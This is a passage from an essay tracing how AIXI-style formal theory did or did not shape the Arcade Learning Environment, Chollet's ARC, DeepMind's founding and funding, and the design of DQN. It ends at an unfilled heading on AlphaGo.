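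ALE runs games through Stella, an existing emulator of the console. The agent sees the raw screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score. The console had only 128 bytes of memory, so a modern computer can run a game at up to 6,000 frames per second, 100 times normal speed. In the main experiments, an agent could practise on each game for up to 90 million frames, or about 17 days of play at normal speed. The emulator can produce that many frames in a little over four hours.

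Researchers had been testing learning agents on a handful of small problems, often after adjusting the program for each one. MC-AIXI's planning horizon, for example, differed from problem to problem. Bellemare and colleagues objected that this rewards methods that happen to fit the chosen problems, and hides how much expert work it takes to adapt a method to a new problem. They proposed adjusting a method on five training games and then running it, unchanged, on 50 new games picked at random from 123 suitable titles.

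The first learning agents used SARSA, a standard method related to Q-learning, with several ways of summarising the screen. They beat trivial strategies, such as holding down a single button, in 40 of the 55 games. One summary, DISCO, was designed to identify objects on the screen. It did reasonably well on the training games but much worse on the others, scoring 70 in Zaxxon where another method scored 3,365. The researchers would have missed this weakness if they had used only the five training games.

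They also tested UCT, the planning method that MC-AIXI adapted, using the emulator as a perfect model of each game. The table gives scores for five games, the first two from the training set. The human player had never played Atari 2600 games before.

| Game | Human beginner | Best learning agent | UCT with the emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 620 | 987 | 290,700 |
| Seaquest | 156 | 665 | 5,132 |
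| Boxing | −2 | 44 | 100 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,087 | 6,459 | 12,860 |
| Zaxxon | 820 | 3,365 | 22,610 |

UCT took about 15 seconds to choose each action, which was about 180 times too slow for real-time play at 12 actions per second. But its scores showed how much room learning agents had to improve.

After ALE, a team could no longer claim that its agent was general because it solved a few hand-picked problems. ALE provided a shared set of games and a public program to run them, so groups that had never worked together could compare results. Hard games also gave researchers definite problems to solve. Bellemare and colleagues noted, for example, that Montezuma's Revenge seemed to require planning far beyond what their methods could do. DeepMind developed DQN on ALE, which is the clearest sign of its influence. Besides measuring progress, ALE changed what researchers worked on by making learning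 from raw images across many games a standard goal.

The formal theory's role in this is much less certain. The paper's introduction cites Hutter's 2005 book, Legg's 2008 thesis and work by Stuart Russell as attempts to formalise general AI. The same paragraph mentions three competitions and research on lifelong learning as signs of interest in general agents. Such a citation is weak evidence of influence. ALE's design uses neither complexity nor a reference machine. Legg and Hutter's formula contains a rule for averaging scores across environments, but Bellemare and colleagues did not adopt it and treated summarising results as a problem that needed more work.

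The evidence for influence through a person is better, since Veness co-wrote the MC-AIXI, AIQ and ALE papers within about three years. He may well have brought to ALE the conviction that an agent should face many unfamiliar environments. But Yavar Naddaf, a co-author of the ALE paper, had already written an Alberta thesis on Atari agents in 2010, when Veness was still working on MC-AIXI in Australia. Three of the five screen and memory summaries in the ALE paper, including DISCO, came from that thesis. The General Game Playing competition, in which programs receive the rules of unfamiliar games, had been running since 2005. So some kind of Atari test would very probably have appeared at about the same time without AIXI or the universal intelligence measure, though Veness's background may have affected how ambitious ALE was.

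### Chollet's definition and ARC

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought tests like ALE measured the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can give a program skill at any known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. With unlimited practice, a program could play any video game by storing a vast number of situations and looking up the closest match. ALE's test games were new to the first methods, but the agents still practised on each one before the researchers scored them, and later developers knew the whole list.

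This is a direct disagreement with Legg and Hutter, who wrote that they did not care whether a capable agent used a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of precomputed answers. For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula, in slightly simplified notation, is

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p(C)\,\frac{G}{P + E}\,\right]$$

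The average covers a chosen range of tasks, T. The required level of skill is θ, and ω is the value people place on reaching it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The fraction compares how far the system had to generalise (G) with the information it had from built-in knowledge (P) and experience (E).

Chollet defines these three quantities with algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Legg and Hutter's K also comes from this theory. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task has 100 bits. If the system's starting state already contains 20 of them, P is 0.2. If the shortest program that performed best in training still leaves 50 bits missing, G is 0.5. A fast learner that needs 30 bits of relevant new information has an E of 0.3 and scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3),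 or 1. A slow learner that has to receive much of that information again, for a total of 80 bits, has an E of 0.8 and scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. A system with the whole solution built in has a G of about zero, so it scores almost nothing however well it performs.

He also doubted that the simplest explanation of past data is the best guide to the future. Suppose the data are −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The rule that positive numbers are true is very short, but it fails if −0.1 is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly. The example counts against relying on the single shortest program, but it is weaker against AIXI, which keeps every program that fits the data and gives longer ones less weight.

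Chollet disagreed with Legg and Hutter most sharply about scope. They wanted one absolute scale for all agents, free of human bias. He compared intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb but would not survive on Venus, so human fitness is not universal. Human minds are similarly specialised. People are good at finding short routes between points on a map but bad at finding the longest one. He concluded that a useful test has to choose a range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range we can meaningfully assess. That seems right for a practical test, and the results of Insa-Cabrera and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of measuring all agents on one scale.

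Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three examples of an input grid and its correct output, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The solver gets three attempts and must get every cell right. Chollet limited the required knowledge to what psychologists think people are born with or learn very early, such as the idea of an object, small numbers and basic geometry. He kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. He made most of the puzzles by hand because a developer might reverse-engineer a program that generated them.

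ARC does not compute Chollet's formula. One of the main weaknesses he listed is that the test does not measure how much generalisation its puzzles require. The formula explains why the test limits practice and prior knowledge, but he also took these principles from psychometrics, the study of mental testing. The format resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s. He could probably have designed much the same test without the mathematics. The mathematical ideas he did use came from algorithmic information theory, which predates AIXI by decades. He used the theory of AIXI itself mostly as a position to argue against.

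### What ARC scores show

In 2019 Chollet thought no existing machine learning technique could approach ARC. By 2026 the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, were nearly saturated. *PotARCin* (2026) attributes this to progress in reasoning models.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since released ARC-AGI-2 and, in March 2026, ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments. Chollet had suggested a more interactive format in 2019. This format brings the test closer to Legg and Hutter's picture of an agent learning in an unknown environment, except that people choose the environments. Humans can solve all of them, but frontier AI systems scored below 1% when the test came out, leaving far more room for improvement than remained on ARC-AGI-1.

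High scores may hide large differences in efficiency, which is what Chollet wanted to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. *PotARCin* also raises the question of whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related ones.

ARC did steer some research. The 2026 survey describes systems built for the test that search for short programs and adapt to each puzzle as they solve it, roughly as Chollet suggested. But he had also expected a solver to need a special programming language with basic human concepts built in, and he thought creating this language was critical to progress in general AI. General-purpose reasoning models came close to the maximum score on the first test without one. ARC was a prominent test of these models, but it seems mainly to have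 measured their abilities rather than guided their development.

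## The founding and early staff of DeepMind

Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, while he and Veness were developing the AIQ test. Google bought the company in 2014. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on AIXI and the measurement of intelligence, which makes DeepMind the most important case where formal theory may have influenced AI capabilities through a person. DeepMind built some of the best-known AI systems of the 2010s, so even a small role for the theory in its founding could matter more than anything MC-AIXI did.

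### Legg's path to London

Legg wrote his master's thesis in New Zealand in the 1990s on Solomonoff induction, which means predicting with the Solomonoff prior. He later worked for the AI entrepreneur Ben Goertzel, and in 2002 he came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), by which he means a machine that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. TIME notes that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term in 1997, but credits Legg and Goertzel with popularizing it. Legg was therefore already focused on general AI when he began his doctorate under Hutter at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research (IDSIA) in Lugano, Switzerland.

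Legg completed his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008. It explains AIXI and develops the universal intelligence measure. It also includes a result he first published in 2006, which limits how much engineers can hope to get from the theory. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, someone can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The second program generates a sequence that the predictor gets wrong every time, yet it is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. Solomonoff's ideal predictor is exempt only because it is incomputable, so no program can run it and output the opposite.

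Legg also proved that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, mathematicians cannot show that any particular predictor is this powerful. The sequences on which a predictor fails are contrived, so a short learning algorithm may still do very well on real data. But two years before he finished his doctorate, Legg had good reason to doubt that anyone could turn AIXI's short formula into an equally short and general program.

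His practical interests were different. One chapter of the thesis gives a new version of temporal difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that corrects each estimate of future reward using the next one. The new version does not use the Solomonoff prior. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, which is undated but apparently from before DeepMind, Legg told Despres that he was interested in this kind of learning, in neural networks for prediction and control, and in the safety of advanced AI. These interests are closer to DeepMind's later work than anything in AIXI's formula is.

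In 2009 Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, part of University College London, where he met Hassabis.

### Forecasts from computing power

Legg expected general AI within a few decades. He told Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 podcast interview, that he formed this view around 2001 after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil had persuaded him that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for decades. Legg reasoned that algorithms able to exploit this growth would become increasingly valuable, so researchers would probably find some. He thought it should become possible during the 2020s to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected large advances to follow.

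Documents from the period support this recollection. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), a blog post, reported Legg's forecast that human-level AI would arrive around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. Legg started from computer speed, predicting that machines capable of 10^18 operations per second would be commonplace by 2020. This was too optimistic, as no supercomputer reached that speed on the standard test until 2022. He argued that faster computers let researchers search more programs for a good algorithm and use less efficient algorithms. Thinking of AI design as a search through programs fits well with Solomonoff's theory, but Legg's argument doesn't depend on that theory.

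At the end of 2011 Legg said he was leaving his prediction unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. But he seems to have put more weight on later dates than before, since that year he also gave 2050 as the date by which he was 90% confident, well past the end of his earlier interval.

### What Hassabis brought

Hassabis came to general AI by another route, through games and neuroscience. He was a chess master at 13 and lead programmer of the hit video game *Theme Park* at 17. In 1998 he started Elixir Studios, whose main game was supposed to simulate about a million citizens, each with their own beliefs and routines. The version released five years later had a single city and ten factions, and the studio closed in 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London.

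There he studied the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on. Patients with damage to it could not remember past events well, and Hassabis and his colleagues found that they also had trouble imagining new ones. According to a summary of his biography at tianpan.co (2026), this finding was a design principle for him because it suggested that an intelligent system needs an internal model to simulate possible futures. AIXI also plans by simulating futures, but Hassabis got the idea from research on patients. He used games to train agents. "Games are just our training domain," he says in O'Reilly's *Demis Hassabis*, a chapter from a book of interviews with AI researchers.

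*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography of Hassabis, is the fullest recent history of DeepMind. It tells the story largely through Hassabis, whom Mallaby interviewed for more than thirty hours. That access makes the book valuable on Hassabis's motives, but it may also have led Mallaby to give Legg's ideas less space than they deserve.

### Goal, confidence and plan

The theory may have given DeepMind a definition of its goal, confidence that it could reach the goal, or a technical plan. The evidence is strongest for the definition. Legg told Patel that his work on universal intelligence had clarified that intelligence is the ability to perform well in many domains, and that he had found this "quite helpful and enlightening". He was speaking 13 years after the founding, but his account agrees with what he said in 2011. Asked then what milestone would show that human-level AI was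 near, he described a machine that could learn a very wide range of games directly from its senses and apply what it learned in one game to others. This is close to his and Hutter's definition, with games in place of environments.

Hassabis would probably have chosen games anyway, given his career, but Legg's definition could have added a reason to work on many games rather than one. A program that excels only at chess scores poorly on universal intelligence, and its narrowness would also have made it a poor first product for a company that wanted to solve intelligence in general.

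Legg later moved away from the mathematical version. He told Patel that the choice of reference machine remained unresolved, and that emphasising environments like those people live in now seemed most natural to him. This view is closer to Chollet's position than to the universal scale he and Hutter wanted in 2007.

The case that AIXI gave the founders confidence is weaker. According to the tianpan.co summary, AIXI turned general intelligence from a mystical concept into a mathematical object that could be defined and, in principle, approximated. This may well have made the subject feel more respectable to Legg. But an incomputable agent is poor evidence that anyone can build a computable one. The human brain is better evidence, and both founders cited it. Hassabis has called it the only existence proof of general intelligence, and Legg made the same point to Patel. Legg's forecast dates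 for general intelligence came from Kurzweil's trends.

Legg's statements from the time suggest that he did not see AIXI as a technical plan for DeepMind. In 2011, a year after the founding, he said that researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone on how human-level AI would work. The tianpan.co summary is consistent with this, since it credits Hassabis with the scientific framework and Legg with an early understanding of the dangers.

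By 2023 Legg saw more of a connection. He told Patel that AIXI consists of an extremely good sequence predictor with search and a reward signal added, so anyone who has built the predictor has already solved much of the problem. He thought language models had confirmed this. But if DeepMind had followed that plan from the start, we would expect it to have started early on large language models. *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's book, concludes that DeepMind underestimated the gains from scaling around 2019 and fell behind for a while. The company did work on search and reward from early on, but reinforcement learning researchers had studied both for decades without AIXI.

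The theory did influence what Legg worried about. He ended his thesis by discussing the dangers of superintelligent machines, and at DeepMind he pressed for research on safety. Hiring people for this research was hard. He told Patel that the first recruit, in about 2013, would only work on safety part-time because he feared that giving up capabilities work would hurt his career.

### The money

At Stanford in 2026, Hassabis said that DeepMind's original business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The investors who heard this in 2010 "were quite confused" (McDowell, 2026).

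One place to find more sympathetic investors was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of AI. Its founders included Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the creation of superintelligent AI, but around 2005 the institute turned to studying and managing the risks. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* opens in San Francisco in August 2010, with Hassabis about to speak at the summit on different approaches to building general AI. DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*, the page for a podcast episode about him, gives the title of the talk as "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI". Legg also spoke that year, so an investor who attended could have heard Hassabis, the future chief executive, talk about the brain and Legg talk about measuring intelligence.

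Accounts of how the founders met Thiel differ in emphasis. Hassabis has said that he caught Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess, and according to DeepMind's podcast page, his love of chess helped him get start-up funding. Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel at Thiel's home in San Francisco. Both accounts can be true, since Hassabis may have brought up chess after Yudkowsky introduced him.

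Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, paid $2 million for half of the company. Mallaby told Ferriss, in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that Luke Nosek, one of Thiel's partners, drove the investment. Nosek was looking for another founder like Elon Musk and had "fallen in love" with ideas before. Thiel was interested but kept his distance. Hassabis's determination impressed both men. Thiel told Mallaby that most founders have one company in them, and that Hassabis would have been content to build AGI at a university if that had been possible. Thiel also liked investments that other people thought were foolish, as they did this one in 2010.

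That appeal faded. According to *Book review*, Thiel gave up on further investment by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Mallaby gave Ferriss a slightly different account, in which Founders Fund backed out of leading the third round at the last minute but still put some money in. The other partners had been asking what the product was, and Hassabis thought the question showed they did not understand AGI.

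None of these explanations mentions AIXI. This is not conclusive, because investors rarely record every reason for a decision, but the reasons they did record concern a person and an ambition. The financier David Gammon, the most philosophical backer in Mallaby's book, spoke of "finding God's algorithm", but he was talking about AGI in general.

Google later put in far more money. It paid about $650 million for DeepMind, and Mallaby estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on the company's research over the next ten years. DeepMind already had a working program that learned Atari games when Google bought it, so Google did not need a theory to be convinced that the company could build something.

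### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reprinted the message, presented it as retaliation against Yudkowsky, who had been accusing people like Altman of endangering humanity.

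Altman's superlative is hard to take literally, because he was teasing a critic by suggesting that the critic's warnings had backfired, and he had no part in DeepMind's founding. His narrower claim about funding is more credible because it fits Metz's report of the introduction. It is uncertain how much the introduction mattered, since Hassabis was on the conference programme and was looking for Thiel's money, so he might have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky's help.

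Altman credits Yudkowsky with spreading enthusiasm for AGI, which is different from spreading AIXI. Several important figures became enthusiastic about general AI after reading Kurzweil. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", although he agreed with many of its members that a single careful project offered the best chance of safe AI.

The formal theory plausibly helped DeepMind raise money in one way. Legg's thesis won him a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and made him one of the few people with a doctorate who took superintelligence seriously in public. That reputation probably made it easier for Legg and Hassabis, two unknown researchers from London, to get onto the Summit's programme and into Thiel's house. Nobody involved seems to have said so, and the prize and the reputation would have helped just as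 much if the thesis had been about another approach to general AI.

### Whom DeepMind hired

If AIXI had supplied the technical plan, the company would probably have started by hiring people who knew how to approximate it. The table compares four early recruits from deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) with five researchers from Hutter's circle. Hutter's date is the year he joined, 2019. The other dates are those by which each person was publishing from DeepMind, and some had joined earlier.

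| Researcher | Earlier work | At DeepMind by | Main work there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Deep learning under Yann LeCun in New York | 2013 | Atari agents |
| Volodymyr Mnih | Deep learning under Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto | 2013 | Atari agents |
| Alex Graves | Networks with memory, under Schmidhuber and then Hinton | 2013 | Atari agents, networks with memory |
| Daan Wierstra | Neural networks and reinforcement learning under Schmidhuber | 2013 | Atari agents, models that generate data |
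| Joel Veness | MC-AIXI, CTW and the Atari test | 2014 | Atari agents, compression-based prediction |
| Laurent Orseau | Theory of ideal agents, partly with Hutter | 2016 | Agents that people can safely interrupt, search |
| Jan Leike | Doctorate under Hutter | 2017 | Learning from human preferences |
| Tor Lattimore | Doctorate under Hutter | 2018 | Theory of exploration in bandit problems |
| Marcus Hutter | AIXI | 2019 | Theory of prediction |

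All four deep learning researchers co-wrote DeepMind's first Atari paper in December 2013, and none of the five from Hutter's circle did. Veness joined in time to co-write the longer version published in *Nature* in 2015. Leike, Lattimore and Hutter arrived after the Atari program, the sale to Google and the first victories at Go. By then DeepMind could afford theorists, and a founder who knew the theory well had good reason to want them. Their arrival is better evidence that DeepMind supported research on formal agents than that this research created DeepMind.

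David Silver co-wrote both the MC-AIXI paper and the 2013 Atari paper, but he would almost certainly have come to DeepMind even if he had never worked on AIXI. He had been Hassabis's friend since Cambridge and had worked with him at Elixir. According to the tianpan.co summary, he left the games industry after picking up Sutton and Barto's textbook in 2004. He later took his doctorate with Sutton in Alberta.

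Graves and Wierstra had both trained with Schmidhuber at IDSIA, the institute where Legg studied under Hutter. Legg may have helped recruit them. If so, DeepMind gained some of its first deep learning experts simply because of where Legg did his doctorate.

### Whether DeepMind needed AIXI

Hassabis would have wanted to build general AI even without Hutter's theory. Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis had been obsessed with the idea since he was 17. In 2009, however, Legg was one of very few scientists who would admit to sharing that aim. Mallaby even says that a talk Legg gave that year, which predicted superintelligence by 2030, "caused the foundation of DeepMind". This probably oversimplifies, but it suggests that the company would have started later, or in a different form, if the two had not met.

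AIXI seems less essential to DeepMind's founding than Legg himself. In Mallaby's account, the 2009 talk was based on stronger algorithms, more data and faster computers, an argument Legg had taken from Kurzweil before he worked with Hutter. Without AIXI, Legg might not have gone to Lugano or the Gatsby Unit, and might never have met Hassabis. That would be a real effect of the theory, but a doctorate in another branch of machine learning could also have led him to the Gatsby Unit.

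How much DeepMind itself accelerated AI is also uncertain. Legg told Patel that he thought it had, "maybe" by a bit, but that many of the results would have come soon anyway because other groups had similar ideas. Since he has worried about the dangers of AI for most of his career, his admission that DeepMind sped it up carries more weight than his estimate that the effect was small. He was also thinking mainly of research results, but DeepMind provoked competitors too. According to *Book review*, Musk tried to buy the company in early 2014, was still bitter about failing a year later, and then helped to found OpenAI.

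If DeepMind had a large effect on AI capabilities, even a small contribution from AIXI to its founding would matter. Without the theory, the most likely outcome is still a laboratory much like DeepMind, founded at about the same time or a few years later, with Hassabis in charge, Silver working on reinforcement learning and the same deep learning recruits. It might have defined intelligence less precisely and taken longer to hire anyone to work on safety.

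## What DeepMind's Atari and Go programs were made of

DeepMind first became famous for DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the screen, and AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. DeepMind described its game-playing programs in enough detail to trace where most of their parts came from. If AIXI influenced these programs through an algorithm, their equations or references should show some sign of it.

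### How DQN learns

DQN stands for deep Q-network, where Q is the value of an action. Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor, γ. The best possible values obey the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big]$$

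Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over everything the environment might do. An agent that knew the value of each action would only have to pick the action with the highest value.

An agent that doesn't know how its task works cannot calculate the average. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised in 1989, uses each experience as a sample instead. After every move it shifts the old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

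$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Suppose an agent playing Breakout estimates that moving left is worth 2. It moves left, earns a reward of 1 for breaking a brick, and reaches a position where the best action has an estimated value of 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, which is 1.97 above the old estimate. If the learning rate α is 0.1, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × 1.97, or about 2.2.

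Basic Q-learning keeps a table with a separate number for each action in each state. A table doesn't work for Atari because the agent seldom sees exactly the same screen twice. DQN instead uses a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs a value for each joystick action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared gap between estimate and target, and this also changes the estimates for screens that look similar.

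*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) turned each game into an MDP by treating every complete history of screens and actions as a state. Hutter had used the same method and called it artificial, and it was also common in research on partly hidden tasks. DQN made little use of the full history. Its network saw only the last four frames, about a quarter of a second of play. Each frame was reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels.

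DQN has neither half of AIXI's formula. It doesn't predict what the environment will do, and it doesn't search through possible futures.

### Where the parts came from

Mnih and colleagues started from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote in the early 1990s. It trained a small neural network by playing against itself until it reached a superhuman level.

DeepMind also added experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin had described in 1993. DQN stores its most recent million frames and trains on random samples of 32 stored moves. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so training on them in order is inefficient. It can also create a feedback loop. If the network currently rates moving left highest, most new experience comes from the left of the screen, which may distort its estimates further. Random samples mix the agent's recent behaviour with much older behaviour.

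The closest precursor to DQN was neural fitted Q-learning, which Martin Riedmiller published in 2005. It trained a neural network on stored experience to reduce the same kind of error. But each round of training went through all the data, so rounds took longer as experience accumulated. In 2010 Sascha Lange and Riedmiller applied it to camera images, using a separate network that first compressed each image into a few numbers. DQN used a single network to process images and estimate values, and trained it on small batches, which kept the computation per update constant. Riedmiller was one of DQN's seven authors.

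DQN used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image and so can recognise a ball wherever it appears. It ran on a graphics processor with code from Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton's 2012 work on image recognition. Mnih and colleagues cropped the screen to a square only because that code required square images.

A longer paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), added a target network. This copy of the main network calculates the targets and stays unchanged until the program replaces it with a newer copy. Without it, raising the estimate for one screen tends to raise the estimate for the next, very similar screen, which raises the target again. In the Breakout example, the estimate of 3 would rise with the estimate of 2. The researchers also limited the error to between −1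 and 1 for stability, so an error of 1.97 would have counted as 1.

### The results

The 2013 experiments covered seven games from the Arcade Learning Environment. The researchers used the same network and settings throughout, except that DQN received every third frame in Space Invaders and every fourth frame in the other games. Using every fourth frame in Space Invaders made the blinking lasers invisible. The table gives average scores, except for the human expert, whose score is the median after about two hours of play.

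| Game | Best earlier learning agent | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the earlier reinforcement learning agents on all seven games, even though those agents relied on hand-designed descriptions of the screen. Mnih and colleagues claimed the best result on only six, because a program that evolved its networks instead of training them had a higher top score in Space Invaders. DQN beat the human expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong, and did worst against the expert on games that reward long-term strategy. The comparison with humans depends heavily on who is chosen, since this expert scored much higher than the human scores Bellemare and colleagues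 had reported.

In 2015 Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on 49 games. It beat the best existing reinforcement learning methods on 43 of them and achieved more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29. They chose its settings by an "informal search" on five games and then kept those settings fixed, because a systematic search would have required too much computing. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, described the drop in performance when experience replay was switched off as severe.

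These results were a big advance, but the program was less general than "a single algorithm" might suggest. Each game needed a new network, which practised for the equivalent of 38 days, whereas the tester had about two hours. DQN met only half of the milestone that Legg had named in 2011, because it did not apply what it learned in one game to others. Like the earlier agents, it also failed at Montezuma's Revenge.

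### What theory contributed and what it discouraged

The theory of Markov decision processes supplied the learning rule for DQN, DeepMind's Atari program. Without the Bellman equation and Q-learning, the network would have had no target to train on. The theory clearly influenced DQN through an algorithm, but that algorithm had been developed decades earlier, and DeepMind's researchers could find it in standard textbooks.

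Later theory gave reason to doubt that an approach like DQN's would work. In 1995 Leemon Baird constructed a task with six states in which Q-learning's estimates grow without limit. Two years later John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed that a related method can also diverge with nonlinear approximators, which include neural networks.

A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has a single weight, w, and values one screen at w and the next at 2w. There are no rewards, so the correct value of w is 0. If w starts at 10, the screens have values of 10 and 20. The target for the first screen is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, so a training step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises w to 10.98. This also raises the value of the second screen to 21.96, which makes the next target higher. If the program trains only on the move from the first screen to the second, w grows forever. If the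 game ends after the second screen, training on that ending as well would pull w back towards 0.

This kind of divergence can occur only when a program uses a formula or network that ties the values of different states together, takes its targets from its own estimates, and learns off-policy, meaning from experience that its current policy did not produce. Sutton and Barto later named this combination the deadly triad. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), TD-Gammon avoided the problem because it learned only from games that its current policy had played.

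After these results, as Mnih and colleagues recount, most reinforcement learning researchers turned to linear methods, which estimate value as a weighted sum of features and had better theoretical guarantees. They also did so because attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in chess, Go and checkers had gone badly. Many concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice help a program to explore. But giving up neural networks does not ensure that Q-learning converges, since Baird's example is itself linear, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

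Theorists had begun to solve the problem by 2013. David Silver, who co-wrote the DQN paper, had worked with Sutton and others on methods that provably converge when they use a neural network to evaluate a fixed policy, but nobody had extended the proofs to a network that learns to choose its own actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) notes that DQN combines all three ingredients, and that experience replay makes its learning even more off-policy. DQN still learned many games. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that they had no guarantee of convergence but reported that none of their experiments had diverged.

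Guarantees that DQN converges came later and depend on strong assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 proof that a version of DQN converges if the network can represent the true values exactly. In 2008, Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári had found conditions under which learning from frozen targets converges, but neither DQN paper cites their work.

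A lack of computing power probably did more than theory to hold the field back for 15 years. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls that games researchers considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate, and that many students' theses had confirmed this. The graphics processor code that DQN used dates from 2012, a year before DQN. The divergence results may still have kept people from trying smaller versions sooner, since few groups pursued Riedmiller's approach after 2005. Plaat agrees that reinforcement learning has a strong theoretical foundation, but he thinks "experimental and engineering advances" drove the Atari and Go results.

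### DQN's references

The 2015 paper has 33 references. Twelve are about reinforcement learning and planning, nine about neural networks and computer vision, and eight about the brain or animal behaviour. Two concern tests for general agents, and one is a method for visualising data. The remaining one, number 13, is Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence. The paper cites neither Hutter's book on AIXI nor the MC-AIXI paper.

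Mnih and colleagues cite the definition when stating their aim of building one algorithm that could develop many different skills. They call this "a central goal of general artificial intelligence". No equation or design choice in the paper depends on the universal intelligence measure. The citation therefore fits Legg's later account that the theory gave him a clearer idea of the goal. It is modest evidence, because Legg was an author of both papers and would naturally cite his own definition.

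Neither Legg nor Veness co-wrote the 2013 paper, and none of its 26 references is by Legg or Hutter. The paper already had the main algorithm and the aim of building a single agent that could learn as many games as possible. Four of its references are papers Veness wrote with Marc Bellemare and others. One of these describes a predictor that averages over many models of a game, much as CTW does, but the 2013 paper cites it only for its method of scoring agents.

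By 2015 Legg and Veness were both authors. The paper's statement of contributions lists them among ten people who conceived the problem and the technical framework. Veness also helped build the testing platform and write the paper, and Legg helped manage the project. The statement credits the development and testing of the algorithms to Mnih, Kavukcuoglu, Andrei Rusu and Silver. DQN did not use the version of temporal difference learning from Legg's thesis, which would have been the easiest of his ideas to adopt.

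Legg may have encouraged the project from the start in ways that author lists don't show. But even without AIXI, the algorithm would probably have appeared within a year or two. Its components and a shared set of games to test it on were public by the end of 2012, and Riedmiller had been working towards it since 2005.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

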